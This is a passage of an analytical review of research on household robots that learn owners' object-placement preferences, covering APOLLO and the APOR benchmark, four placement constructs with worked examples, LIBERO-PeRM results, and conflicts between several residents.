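If the margin is below a threshold $\tau$, APOLLO uses a language model to decide where the object goes. Otherwise it uses PEM's first choice. The threshold is 0.15 for PARSEC and 0.05 for APOR.

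### A candle and a hammer

In an invented example, a bathroom has one shelf and one cabinet, and each embedding has two numbers. The candle's embedding is (1.0, 0.5). The shelf's embedding is (0.4, 0.2), the embeddings of the objects on it average (0.5, 0.2), and the weighted summary of the scene is (0.1, 0). These three add up to $v_s$ = (1.0, 0.4). With a bias of 0, the shelf's score for the candle is 1.0 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. The candle's other scores are 1.1 for the cabinet and 0.3 for "unplaced". The hammer's scores are 0.2 for the shelf, 0.5 for the cabinet and 2.0 for "unplaced".

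| Object | Shelf | Cabinet | Unplaced | Margin | APOLLO's decision on APOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.04 | Ask the language model |
| Hammer | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.56 | Leave it unplaced |

So abstaining is different from being unsure. PEM predicts with fair confidence that the hammer should not be placed. Its prediction for the candle is uncertain, but the language model may still find a place for it.

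*APRICOT* asks the owner when it is unsure. APOLLO queries a language model instead. This saves the owner the trouble, but the language model has no information about the owner beyond their arrangements. If PEM is unsure because those arrangements include no candles, the language model can only add what most people do with candles. If PEM is unsure because the owner keeps candles in both candidate places, either place would do and the call is unnecessary.

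A large margin can also be misleading. PEM learns from scratch for each owner and doesn't use word embeddings, so it has no information about an object that is missing from the past arrangements. For such an object, only the receptacles' biases reflect the owner's habits, and the rest of the score is mostly noise. In the puzzle with the four garments, PEM couldn't represent the two competing rules, because it would treat black socks as a new object unrelated to the white socks or the black shirt.

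### Ten kinds of invented owner

Collin and Ayub generated APOR by having Gemma-27B, a language model they ran on their own hardware, play ten kinds of owner. "Taxonomic" owners sort strictly by category, "Low Reach" owners use only low and middle receptacles, "Cluttercore" owners fill the room with visible things, and "Exclusionist" owners are selective about which objects get a place at all. Each profile has three synthetic users, for a total of 30. Each user has a kitchen, bathroom, living room, bedroom and office, which makes 150 environments. Users arrange six sets of up to 20 objects in each environment, which makes 900 arrangements.

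These rooms are harder than PARSEC's because each contains three to six pieces of furniture instead of one, and the descriptions avoid hints such as "vegetable drawer". A language model invented 519 of the 581 objects in the catalogue. About half the objects in each set suit the room, and the rest come from the whole catalogue. As in PARSEC, the robot gets five past arrangements and has to complete the sixth. It may start with empty furniture, with a single object missing, or with 5, 10 or 15 objects in place.

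The researchers partly chose how many objects the owners leave out. After Gemma arranged the objects, a program kept a random 40% of the unplaced ones in each arrangement and deleted the rest, which reduced their overall share to 17%. These figures imply that Gemma had originally left out about a third. This may be a sensible way to balance a test, but APOR therefore can't show how often people leave things out. Collin's project page, *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement* (2026), acknowledges how much a benchmark's design controls the behaviour researchers can evaluate.

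### Matching a language model on PARSEC

On PARSEC, where "unplaced" is never the correct answer, APOLLO placed 61% of objects correctly and ContextSortLM placed 59%. APOLLO used ContextSortLM as its language-model assistant, but for only 23% of objects.

PEM alone also scored 59%. Unlike ContextSortLM, it has no common-sense knowledge, but five arrangements were enough for it to do equally well. PARSEC has only 93 kinds of object, so many of the test objects had probably appeared in the same person's earlier arrangements.

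APOLLO's two extra points are weaker evidence. Collin and Ayub chose $\tau$ by trying different values on fixed predictions from PEM and ContextSortLM, and they mention no separate set of users for this step. APOLLO is identical to PEM when $\tau$ is 0 and to ContextSortLM when $\tau$ is above 1. If they picked the value that was most accurate on the test scenarios, the combination couldn't have scored below the better of the two methods. Choosing $\tau$ on some users and testing it on others would show whether the improvement is real.

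### Two systems with opposite faults

For APOR, the researchers ran ContextSortLM with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model, and let it answer "unplaced". The table gives accuracy averaged over the ten profiles.

| System | All objects | Objects the owner placed | Objects the owner left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 25% | 30% | 22% |
| PEM alone | 38% | 17% | 56% |
| APOLLO | 39% | 25% | 47% |

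ContextSortLM is better at choosing a place but usually puts away objects that the owner chose not to place. It was designed to record where each object can go, so it may lose information about what the owner doesn't want in the room. A prompt that emphasised leaving objects unplaced might help, as it did for Yeke and colleagues, but it could also make the model leave too many unplaced.

PEM's accuracy at placing objects is only 17%, far below its 59% on PARSEC. Two likely reasons are the larger rooms and the unseen objects. Five arrangements of 20 objects each contain at most 100 of the 581 objects in the catalogue, so an object drawn at random has at most a 17% chance of having appeared in them. Objects that suit the room come up more often, but PEM still has to guess where to put many objects it has never seen.

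### A robot that never puts anything away

A robot that always abstains gets every left-out object right and every other object wrong, so its accuracy is the share of objects that the owner left out. This is a useful baseline, but the paper doesn't include it. Here it is for five of the ten profiles and for the average of all ten.

| Profile | Always abstaining | ContextSortLM | PEM | APOLLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
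| Exclusionist | 72% | 26% | 77% | 77% |
| Room (sorts by which room things suit) | 41% | 25% | 53% | 47% |
| Taxonomic | 35% | 25% | 44% | 41% |
| Frequency (sorts by how often things get used) | 19% | 25% | 24% | 29% |
| Cluttercore | 3% | 20% | 26% | 28% |
| All ten profiles | 30% | 25% | 38% | 39% |

APOLLO's highest score, 77% for Exclusionist owners, is only five points better than doing nothing. Over all ten profiles, doing nothing scores higher than ContextSortLM. The Cluttercore result is more encouraging for APOLLO, since doing nothing hardly helps there and APOLLO still got 28% right.

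Even this comparison may make the systems look better than they are, because the researchers average accuracy over scenes but seem to calculate the shares of left-out objects over all objects together. Suppose an owner places 15 objects and leaves out three. If the furniture starts empty, a robot that always abstains gets 3 of 18 decisions right, or 17%. If 14 of the 15 objects are already in place, it gets 3 of 4 right, or 75%. Its average over the two scenes is 46%, but only 6 of the 22 decisions (27%) concern left-out objects.

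A system that places nothing could therefore score well above 30% and perhaps match APOLLO. The published results also suggest that more than 30% of the objects in a typical scene are left out. If the share were 30%, PEM's accuracies of 17% on objects that should be placed and 56% on those that should be left out would combine to about 29%, but its reported overall accuracy is 38%. This is a rough check, because accuracy and the share of left-out objects both vary between profiles.

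Accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. An owner can see a towel the robot left on the floor, but might spend a long time looking for a hammer it put in a drawer. A robot that abstains a little too often may therefore be easier to live with than one that puts everything somewhere, although an owner would soon give up on a robot that never tidied.

### Asking a model that is worse at abstaining

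APOLLO sends 57% of the objects in APOR to the language model. Compared with PEM alone, this raises accuracy on objects that have a place from 17% to 25%, but lowers it on left-out objects from 56% to 47%.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied systems in which a small model passes difficult cases to a larger one. They showed that the best rule passes on a case $x$ only if

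$$P(\text{large model is right on } x) - P(\text{small model is right on } x) > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of using the large model. APOLLO's margin is at best a guide to the second probability. That is enough if the large model is about equally reliable on every case, but it can fail when the large model is good at only some of them.

Judging by the average scores, using ContextSortLM raises the chance of a correct answer from 17% to 30% for an object that has a place, but lowers it from 56% to 22% for one that the owner left unplaced. The robot isn't told in advance which kind of object it has, but PEM's first choice is a clue. APOLLO could use ContextSortLM only when PEM's top two options are both real receptacles, and keep PEM's first choice when one of them is "unplaced".

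Jitkrittum and colleagues also found that passing uncertain cases to a larger model can be wasteful when the correct answers are partly random. An owner with flexible preferences creates the same problem, because a larger model can't predict a random choice any better than a small one.

In the most complex third of APOR's rooms, asking the language model no longer helped overall. APOLLO scored 33% there and PEM alone 34%.

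### Errors already in the scene

A real room may already contain misplaced objects, such as a cup that a guest put on the wrong shelf. APOR has 1,992 additional scenarios in which some of the objects already placed are on the wrong receptacles. With two errors among ten objects, ContextSortLM's overall accuracy fell from 24.3% to 22.9%, APOLLO's from 35.9% to 35.4%, and PEM's from 37.0% to 36.9%. With one error among five objects, no system's score changed by more than 0.3 points.

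Collin and Ayub interpret this as a sign that PEM and APOLLO are relatively robust. But PEM may make little use of the current scene, in which case errors there can't do much harm. PEM scored higher with ten correctly placed objects than with five (37.0% against 29.6%), but that may not be because it uses the scene. When more objects are already in place, more of the remaining ones are things the owner left out, so a robot that always abstained would improve too.

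The test also gives a robot no credit for noticing the misplaced cup and moving it. To do that, the robot would have to infer the owner's habits from the scene while allowing that some objects in it may be misplaced.

### A language model playing the householder

Collin and Ayub say that APOR isn't validated human preference data. Their program checks that each arrangement has a valid structure, but nobody has checked whether people who can't reach high shelves arrange their rooms the way the synthetic Low Reach users do. Synthetic users are still practical because researchers can create owners with unusual habits who would be hard to recruit.

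Such substitutes have represented individuals poorly in surveys. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had language models answer questions as people with particular demographic characteristics. None of the four models predicted individual answers better than the strongest simple statistical baseline. The models also exaggerated differences between groups. Politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks but up to roughly 67% in the models' answers, and using larger models didn't fix this.

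The same exaggeration seems likely in APOR, although arranging a bathroom is different from answering a survey. A language model prompted to be "Taxonomic" may sort by category far more strictly than a real person with that tendency. That should make the synthetic users easier to predict, but every system scored lower on APOR than on PARSEC, probably in part because of APOR's larger rooms and catalogue. Gemma may also have been inconsistent from one arrangement to the next, since it was shown at most three of the user's earlier ones. Nobody has measured how well Gemma would reproduce its own choices, so it is unclear how far 39% is from the best possible score.

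Such problems would be hard to correct for afterwards. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested software agents with both simulated users and people in the United States. The agents did worse with simulated users than with people on the hardest tasks, but better on moderately difficult ones.

*When to Personalize Household Object Search* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulated households more closely on real people. The researchers asked 200 people where they keep 15 objects, such as mugs and keys, and trained a language model on the answers before using it to generate movements of objects around a home. They warn that without such a step, the output may reflect the model's own common sense. The participants later rated the plausibility of the generated movements at 3.85 out of 5 on average.

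But plausible movements can be inaccurate. In blind comparisons, the same people usually preferred predictions based on what most people do over ones tailored to a resident's personality. Excluding ties, they chose the tailored predictions in only 28% of comparisons for objects that tend to have a fixed place, such as toothbrushes, and 36% for objects that move around more, such as phones.

### Keeping the cupboard's contents at home

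PEM can run on an ordinary computer in the home. Llama-3.3-70B ran on two H100s, which are expensive data-centre chips, so most households using it would have to send their questions to a company's server. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) considers the risk from an "honest-but-curious" server, which returns correct answers but examines everything it receives.

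Household robots have already exposed people's homes. MIT Technology Review's *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet* (2022) reports that pictures from development versions of a robot vacuum ended up in private social media groups after the manufacturer sent them to a firm whose workers label images. The manufacturer said the people using these robots had agreed to the recording. More recently, Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* reports that a man trying to control his own DJI vacuum gained access to roughly 7,000 others. DJI fixed the fault in February 2026.

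A text list of objects is less revealing than a photograph, but it can still include the medicines in a bathroom cabinet. APOLLO's privacy benefit is also smaller than one might expect from the 23% figure for PARSEC, because the robot needs the language model for at least one object in 62% of the scenes. The prompt contains the current scene and a summary of the owner's preferences, so a question about one candle can reveal what else is in the cabinet.

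The time savings are also uncertain. The paper's text gives 8.401 seconds per PARSEC scene for ContextSortLM and 0.102 seconds for PEM, while its runtime table gives 4.850 and 0.00017 seconds. The figures below are from the table, which covers both benchmarks.

| Seconds per case | PARSEC | APOR |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 4.850 | 20.273 |
| PEM alone | 0.00017 | 0.00061 |
| APOLLO (estimated) | 1.12 | 11.56 |

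Collin and Ayub estimated APOLLO's times by multiplying ContextSortLM's time by the fraction of objects that APOLLO sends to it. By this estimate, APOLLO is 4.3 times as fast as ContextSortLM on PARSEC and 1.8 times as fast on APOR. But asking about one object may take nearly as long as asking about five, because the language model processes the same preferences and scene either way. If every call took the full 4.850 seconds, the average on PARSEC would be 0.62 calls × 4.850 seconds, or about 3 seconds, and APOLLO would be only 1.6 times as fast.

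An owner would hardly notice the difference in speed, since TidyBot's robot needed 15 to 20 seconds to put away each object. Privacy and the price of the calls are better reasons to use a local model. A household that cares mainly about these could use PEM alone, which in the published scores is two points less accurate on PARSEC and one point less accurate on APOR.

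## Separating what people share from what differs: four reasons for placement and LIBERO-PeRM

APOLLO's small network learns each owner's preferences from scratch, whereas Housekeep gives every owner the answer that a majority chose. Two people may put their mugs in different places for much the same reasons, so a middle approach is to give the robot those reasons and have it learn only how much each one matters to its owner. Fashae and colleagues propose four reasons, which they call constructs, and describe each person by four weights.

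### Four reasons for putting things away

Spatial practicality means putting things where they fit the room and its furniture, such as a wide pan in the deep drawer by the stove. Habitual convenience means keeping often-used things within easy reach, so the everyday coffee goes at the front of the shelf and the fondue set goes on top of the cupboard. Semantic coherence means keeping related things together, such as the filters with the coffee. Commonsense appropriateness means putting things where most people would expect them, which includes following safety rules like keeping bleach away from food.

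The researchers turn each construct into a score between 0 and 1. The habitual score for one object is

$$1 - (u - \alpha)^2,$$

where $u$ is how often the person uses the object, relative to the one they use most, and $\alpha$ is how easy the receptacle is to reach. With invented values, a mug in daily use ($u = 1$) scores 0.99 on a handy worktop ($\alpha = 0.9$) and 0.51 on a high shelf ($\alpha = 0.3$). A fondue set with $u = 0.1$ would score only 0.36 on the worktop, so the formula also keeps rarely used things out of the handiest places.

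The spatial score falls as objects get further from their preferred locations. The semantic score rises when related objects are close together and unrelated ones are apart. For the commonsense score, the researchers ask a language model how suitable each placement is. The total for an arrangement $X$ is

$$R(X) = \sum_{m=1}^{4} w_m f_m(X),$$

where $f_m$ is the score for construct $m$ and $w_m$ is the weight this person gives it. Unlike the numbers in NeatNet's user vector, each weight has a meaning that an owner could read and correct.

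### One mug, two kitchens

Suppose Maya and Tom both have a worktop by the kettle and a cupboard full of crockery. They agree on how well each place scores on all four constructs, but they give the constructs different weights. The numbers here are invented.

| Construct | Worktop | Cupboard | Maya's weight | Tom's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial practicality | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Habitual convenience | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
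| Semantic coherence | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Commonsense appropriateness | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

For Maya, the worktop scores 0.78 and the cupboard 0.59, so the robot leaves her mug by the kettle. For Tom, the worktop scores 0.60 and the cupboard 0.77, so it puts his away.

A single placement already narrows down Maya's weights. If she chose the worktop over the cupboard, then

$$0.6\,w_{\text{habitual}} > 0.3\,w_{\text{spatial}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{semantic}} + 0.3\,w_{\text{commonsense}}.$$

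The robot could use this to guess that she also wants an unseen object, such as a new tin of tea, near the kettle. A TidyBot rule about mugs wouldn't cover the tin. However, the robot would also need to know how often she drinks tea. Fashae and colleagues took people's weights from a questionnaire and left learning them from examples to future work, so the idea that a few examples would be enough is plausible but untested.

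### Sixty-three people explain themselves

The questionnaire came from an online study in which 63 people dragged objects into receptacles in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. They arranged each room from scratch and then improved an existing arrangement. After each task, they rated their satisfaction and how much they agreed with 12 statements, three for each construct, such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine." The statements didn't name the constructs.

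To check whether people treat these as four separate reasons, the researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that tend to get similar answers. They found four groups, which together explained 61% of the variation in the answers. The groups mostly matched the four reasons, and semantic coherence was the clearest. But one statement about habits fitted better with the spatial group, and one about common sense fitted weakly with both the spatial group (0.35) and its own (0.34). The groups were also moderately correlated with each other (0.30 to 0.48).

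So the constructs are distinguishable but overlap. For example, a mug by the kettle is handy, close to where its owner needs it, and next to a related object. The same 63 people each supplied four sets of answers, so new participants would better test whether the four groups are stable.

Each standard-deviation increase in people's ratings of the spatial or semantic statements was associated with about three times the odds of being more satisfied with their arrangement. The odds were 1.9 times as high for habitual convenience and 1.6 times as high for common sense, though the common-sense result could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people use common sense to rule out unsafe or odd places, and use the other three reasons to choose among the rest.

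In between 21% and 32% of the written explanations, people mentioned something else. Some of these themes, such as a missing hook or a shelf out of reach, fit the existing constructs well enough, but aesthetics and the influence of other people did not.

The participants' arrangements differed a lot. The researchers scored each pair of participants by dividing the number of placements they shared by the number of distinct placements they made between them. For two people who each place ten objects and agree on $k$ of them, the score is $k/(20-k)$. The average score was 0.33 in the kitchen, or agreement on about five objects in ten, and 0.22 in the living room, or three to four in ten.

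### A throw pillow in a bowl

The researchers then gave each person's weights to a planner, a program that tries many partial arrangements and builds on those that score best. They report results for only four participants, whom they chose because their weights differed.

| Participant's highest weight | Room | Spatial, habitual, semantic, commonsense | Placement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic coherence | Kitchen | 0.26, 0.21, 0.30, 0.23 | 90% |
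| Habitual convenience | Kitchen | 0.34, 0.40, 0.18, 0.08 | 80% |
| Spatial practicality | Living room | 0.37, 0.29, 0.17, 0.17 | 60% |
| None | Living room | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 40% |

These figures don't show that the constructs improve a robot's placements, because there are no results from another method to compare them with. Judging by the overlap between participants, a rough baseline is that copying a random participant's arrangement would get about 50% right in the kitchen and 36% in the living room. The planner did clearly better than that in the kitchen but hardly better in one of the two living rooms. Putting each object in its most popular place would be harder to beat. The most direct test would be to run the planner with somebody else's weights and see whether its accuracy fell.

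It is also unclear how much the planner relied on the weights. Its preferred location for each object came from arrangements people had made from scratch in the same room, and the paper doesn't specify whether these included the tested person's own. If they did, the planner could have placed many objects correctly by returning them to where that person had put them a few minutes earlier.

The planner made some strange mistakes, such as putting a throw pillow in a decorative bowl in both living rooms, though both participants had put theirs on the sofa. A weighted sum allows this because good scores on other constructs can make up for a terrible one on common sense. If common sense is really a filter, the planner should exclude places that fail it before applying the owner's weights to the rest.

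### Habits without a reason

The weights can't represent every preference. Suppose a woman keeps her late father's mug on the study windowsill, where it is in the way, hard to reach, far from the other crockery and not where anybody would look for a mug. If the windowsill scores lower than the kitchen cupboard on all four constructs, then

$$\sum_m w_m f_m(\text{windowsill}) < \sum_m w_m f_m(\text{cupboard})$$

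for every possible set of weights. The robot would put the mug in the cupboard whatever it learned about her priorities. More examples wouldn't help, though a simple list of exceptions would.

The researchers' formulas leave one way around this. If the robot infers an object's preferred location from where the owner has put it before, the windowsill can get a high spatial score. The robot then leaves the mug where she wants it, but would explain that the windowsill is practical. She might then correct the weight for practicality, which would make the robot start moving other things.

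A robot could instead decide object by object whether to rely on what most people do. In their study of searching for household objects, Li and colleagues also had their 200 participants rate how fixed each object's place is, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). For objects averaging at least 4.3, such as toothbrushes, their system predicts the room from what most people do. For objects averaging 3.8 or below, such as phones, it predicts the room from the resident's personality, and for objects in between it combines the two predictions. In simulated homes, the prediction based on personality was correct 61.0% of the time for the least fixed objects, compared with 47.8% for the prediction based on what most people do. The two were about equally accurate for the most fixed objects.

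That gain is partly built in, because a language model given the same personality traits generated the simulated residents' movements. The rating also mixes up whether an object's place is fixed within a home and whether it is the same across homes. Someone's keys may always hang on the same hook, but that hook is in a different place in every home. A tidying robot needs personal information most for objects like these.

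### The same chore, done one person's way

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the goal of a chore as the same for everybody, with preferences affecting only how the robot reaches it. The benchmark adds 37 preferences to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Eight concern movement, such as keeping away from the stove, and 14 concern handling, such as picking things up by the handle. The other 15 form a "user profile" and affect which object or place the robot chooses. Only two of these name a receptacle: "Upper drawer for food and drink" and "Middle drawer for kitchenware".

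Both sound like rules that TidyBot might write. Here the rule is in the prompt, so the robot doesn't have to infer it from past arrangements. The robot must still carry out the rule with a camera and an arm, which TidyBot's written benchmark didn't test.

The researchers give each run two scores. Task success is 1 if the robot completed the chore and 0 if it didn't. A separate label $d$ of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1 records how well it followed the preference. Over $N$ runs, preference satisfaction is

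$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{task completed in run } n] \times d_n,$$

so following the preference earns nothing if the chore fails. Take four invented runs in which a robot has to carry a mug by its handle to a plate. It does so perfectly once, delivers the mug with a label of 1/4 once and with a label of 0 once, and drops it once after gripping the handle correctly. Task success is 3/4, while preference satisfaction is (1 + 1/4 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.31.

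Placement accuracy alone can't separate these failures. If the milk ends up on the floor, any owner would be unhappy, and the robot needs a better grip. If it ends up in the wrong drawer, the robot may handle objects well and only need to learn this owner's preferences.

### Able to do the chore, but not as asked

The researchers tested six vision-language-action models without training them on the preferences. Each pair below gives task success and then preference satisfaction, in percent.

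| Model | No preference (task only) | Movement | Handling | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 97.5 / 24.4 | 100.0 / 25.0 | 19.1 / 19.1 |
| π0-fast | 86.9 | 80.0 / 27.6 | 73.1 / 18.3 | 17.7 / 17.7 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3 | 90.0 / 20.7 | 76.9 / 11.5 | 9.8 / 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2 | 70.0 / 7.3 | 64.1 / 3.2 | 3.9 / 3.9 |
| UniVLA | 80.8 | 90.0 / 10.2 | 71.8 / 3.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 60.0 | 16.7 / 4.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

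π0.5, the Physical Intelligence model that put dishes in the sink, completed nearly every chore that came with a movement or handling preference but mostly ignored the preference. Its 25% probably doesn't mean that it did as asked one time in four. In both columns, satisfaction is almost exactly a quarter of task success, which is what it would be if every completed run got the label 1/4.

The user-profile column is the relevant one for drawers, and its two scores are identical for every model. This suggests that the chore itself counted as failed whenever the robot chose the wrong object or drawer. If so, the placement scores don't distinguish the milk on the floor from the milk in the wrong drawer. Li and colleagues also don't report the two drawer preferences separately.

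Training helped a lot in familiar scenes. After π0.5 was trained on demonstrations of these tasks, it scored 86.7% for task success and 85.2% for preference satisfaction on user profiles. When the objects and furniture were moved to new layouts, these scores fell to 34.0% and 20.6%, even though the tasks and preferences were the same. The instruction still stated the preference in words, so the model had no new rule to learn.

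The order of training also mattered. When the researchers trained the model on ordinary chores first and preferences afterwards, its success rate on ordinary chores was only 52.3%, compared with 91.0% when they trained it on both together. A robot that keeps learning its owner's preferences at home could therefore get worse at ordinary chores unless it keeps practising them too.

Owners usually have more than one preference, but a model that had learned two preferences separately satisfied both at once only 25.0% of the time. These tests may already understate what models can do, since they leave out newer ones such as π0.7, which Physical Intelligence presented in 2026.

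### When two people share the kitchen

Maya and Tom might live together and want the same mug in different places. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* that most research on personal robots avoids this problem by assuming a single user. Very little work deals with conflicting placements in one home. *Household navigation and manipulation for everyday object rearrangement tasks* (2023) comes close, with two users who want the same mug in different places, but the researchers ran separate trials for each user, so the robot never had to choose. The household memory in *RobotAgentBench* assumes that the residents have already settled where things go.

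Some LIBERO-PeRM prompts do contain two conflicting preferences, and the benchmark counts whichever the robot satisfied better. A robot that always obeyed Maya and never Tom could therefore get full marks. Preference satisfaction was 47.8% in these conflicts, compared with 63.4% in the ordinary test. The researchers acknowledge that they don't test whether a robot notices a conflict, weighs the two sides or asks for guidance.

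Such situations are hard for language models. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models by having them control a household robot in simulated homes, including those of couples and roommates. All the leading models did worst in the set of episodes about managing several people, especially when they had to reconcile competing requests. These episodes aren't specifically about tidying, and the researchers designed each one to have a single appropriate outcome, which a disagreement about where a mug belongs may not have.

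Civit and colleagues propose a way to decide. Each option starts with a strength $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and people's reasons support or attack it. If $E$ is the total strength of the supporting reasons minus that of the attacking ones, the option's final strength is

$$\tau + (1-\tau)\frac{E^2}{1+E^2} \ \text{ if } E > 0, \qquad \tau - \tau\,\frac{E^2}{1+E^2} \ \text{ if } E \le 0.$$

In an invented example, the option of keeping the mug on the worktop starts at 0.5. Maya's reason for it, that she uses the mug every morning, has a strength of 0.8. Tom's reason against it, that the worktop is crowded, has a strength of 0.4. $E$ is therefore 0.4, and the option rises to 0.57. If the robot sees that a small child is visiting, it can add another objection with a strength of 0.7. $E$ becomes −0.3 and the option falls to 0.46, so the robot may choose the cupboard until the child goes home.

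The residents can follow this reasoning, which is an advantage over a trained network. But somebody has to choose the starting numbers, which largely determine who wins. Civit and colleagues demonstrated the method on a robot that mediates between a caregiver and a care recipient during a health assessment, so its use for tidying is still speculative.

Two people who disagree often reach an answer that neither started with. In *Choosing Together*, Bilau, Baru and colleagues (2026) observed four couples and two individuals designing kitchen cabinets from cards. One member of each couple had a cognitive impairment or concerns about their memory. In one couple, the spouse who helped with care preferred closed cabinets, which felt more protected, while the other wanted to see what was inside. They chose a glass door. The researchers selected ten decisions for close study, and five involved disagreement.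 Two of those ended in a compromise, and in the other three the person with the cognitive difficulty got their way. The study was small and looked at furniture, with no robot, so it can't show how often couples compromise about where mugs go.

Agreement can also be misleading. Another couple chose a pull-out tray for different reasons. The person with the cognitive difficulty wanted to see everything, and the care partner had joint problems that made low cabinets hard to use. A robot that recorded only the choice would treat their preferences as identical. But if they later moved the tray to waist height, the care partner would have little need for it to pull out, but her spouse would still want to see everything. Bilau and colleagues recommend recording who gave which reason, and keeping disagreements on record instead of averaging them.

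Averaging would work badly for Maya and Tom. Their scores add up to 1.38 for the worktop and 1.36 for the cupboard, so the robot would choose the worktop and Tom would get his clearly worse option every day. The robot can also use their reasons to look for other places that might suit them both, which it couldn't do from two lists of preferred receptacles. Suppose an open shelf above the kettle scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 on the four constructs. It would be worth 0.76 to Maya and 0.74 to Tom, almost as much as their favourites.

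Some conflicts have no such shelf. *CoHABIT* (2026) compares furniture layouts by simulating the residents' routines, and some layouts make life easier for one resident and harder for the other. The weights also don't show how much a conflict matters to each person. Maya's weights and Tom's weights each add up to 1, so the robot treats the conflict as equally important to both, even if Tom hardly cares about the mug and Maya would be annoyed every morning.
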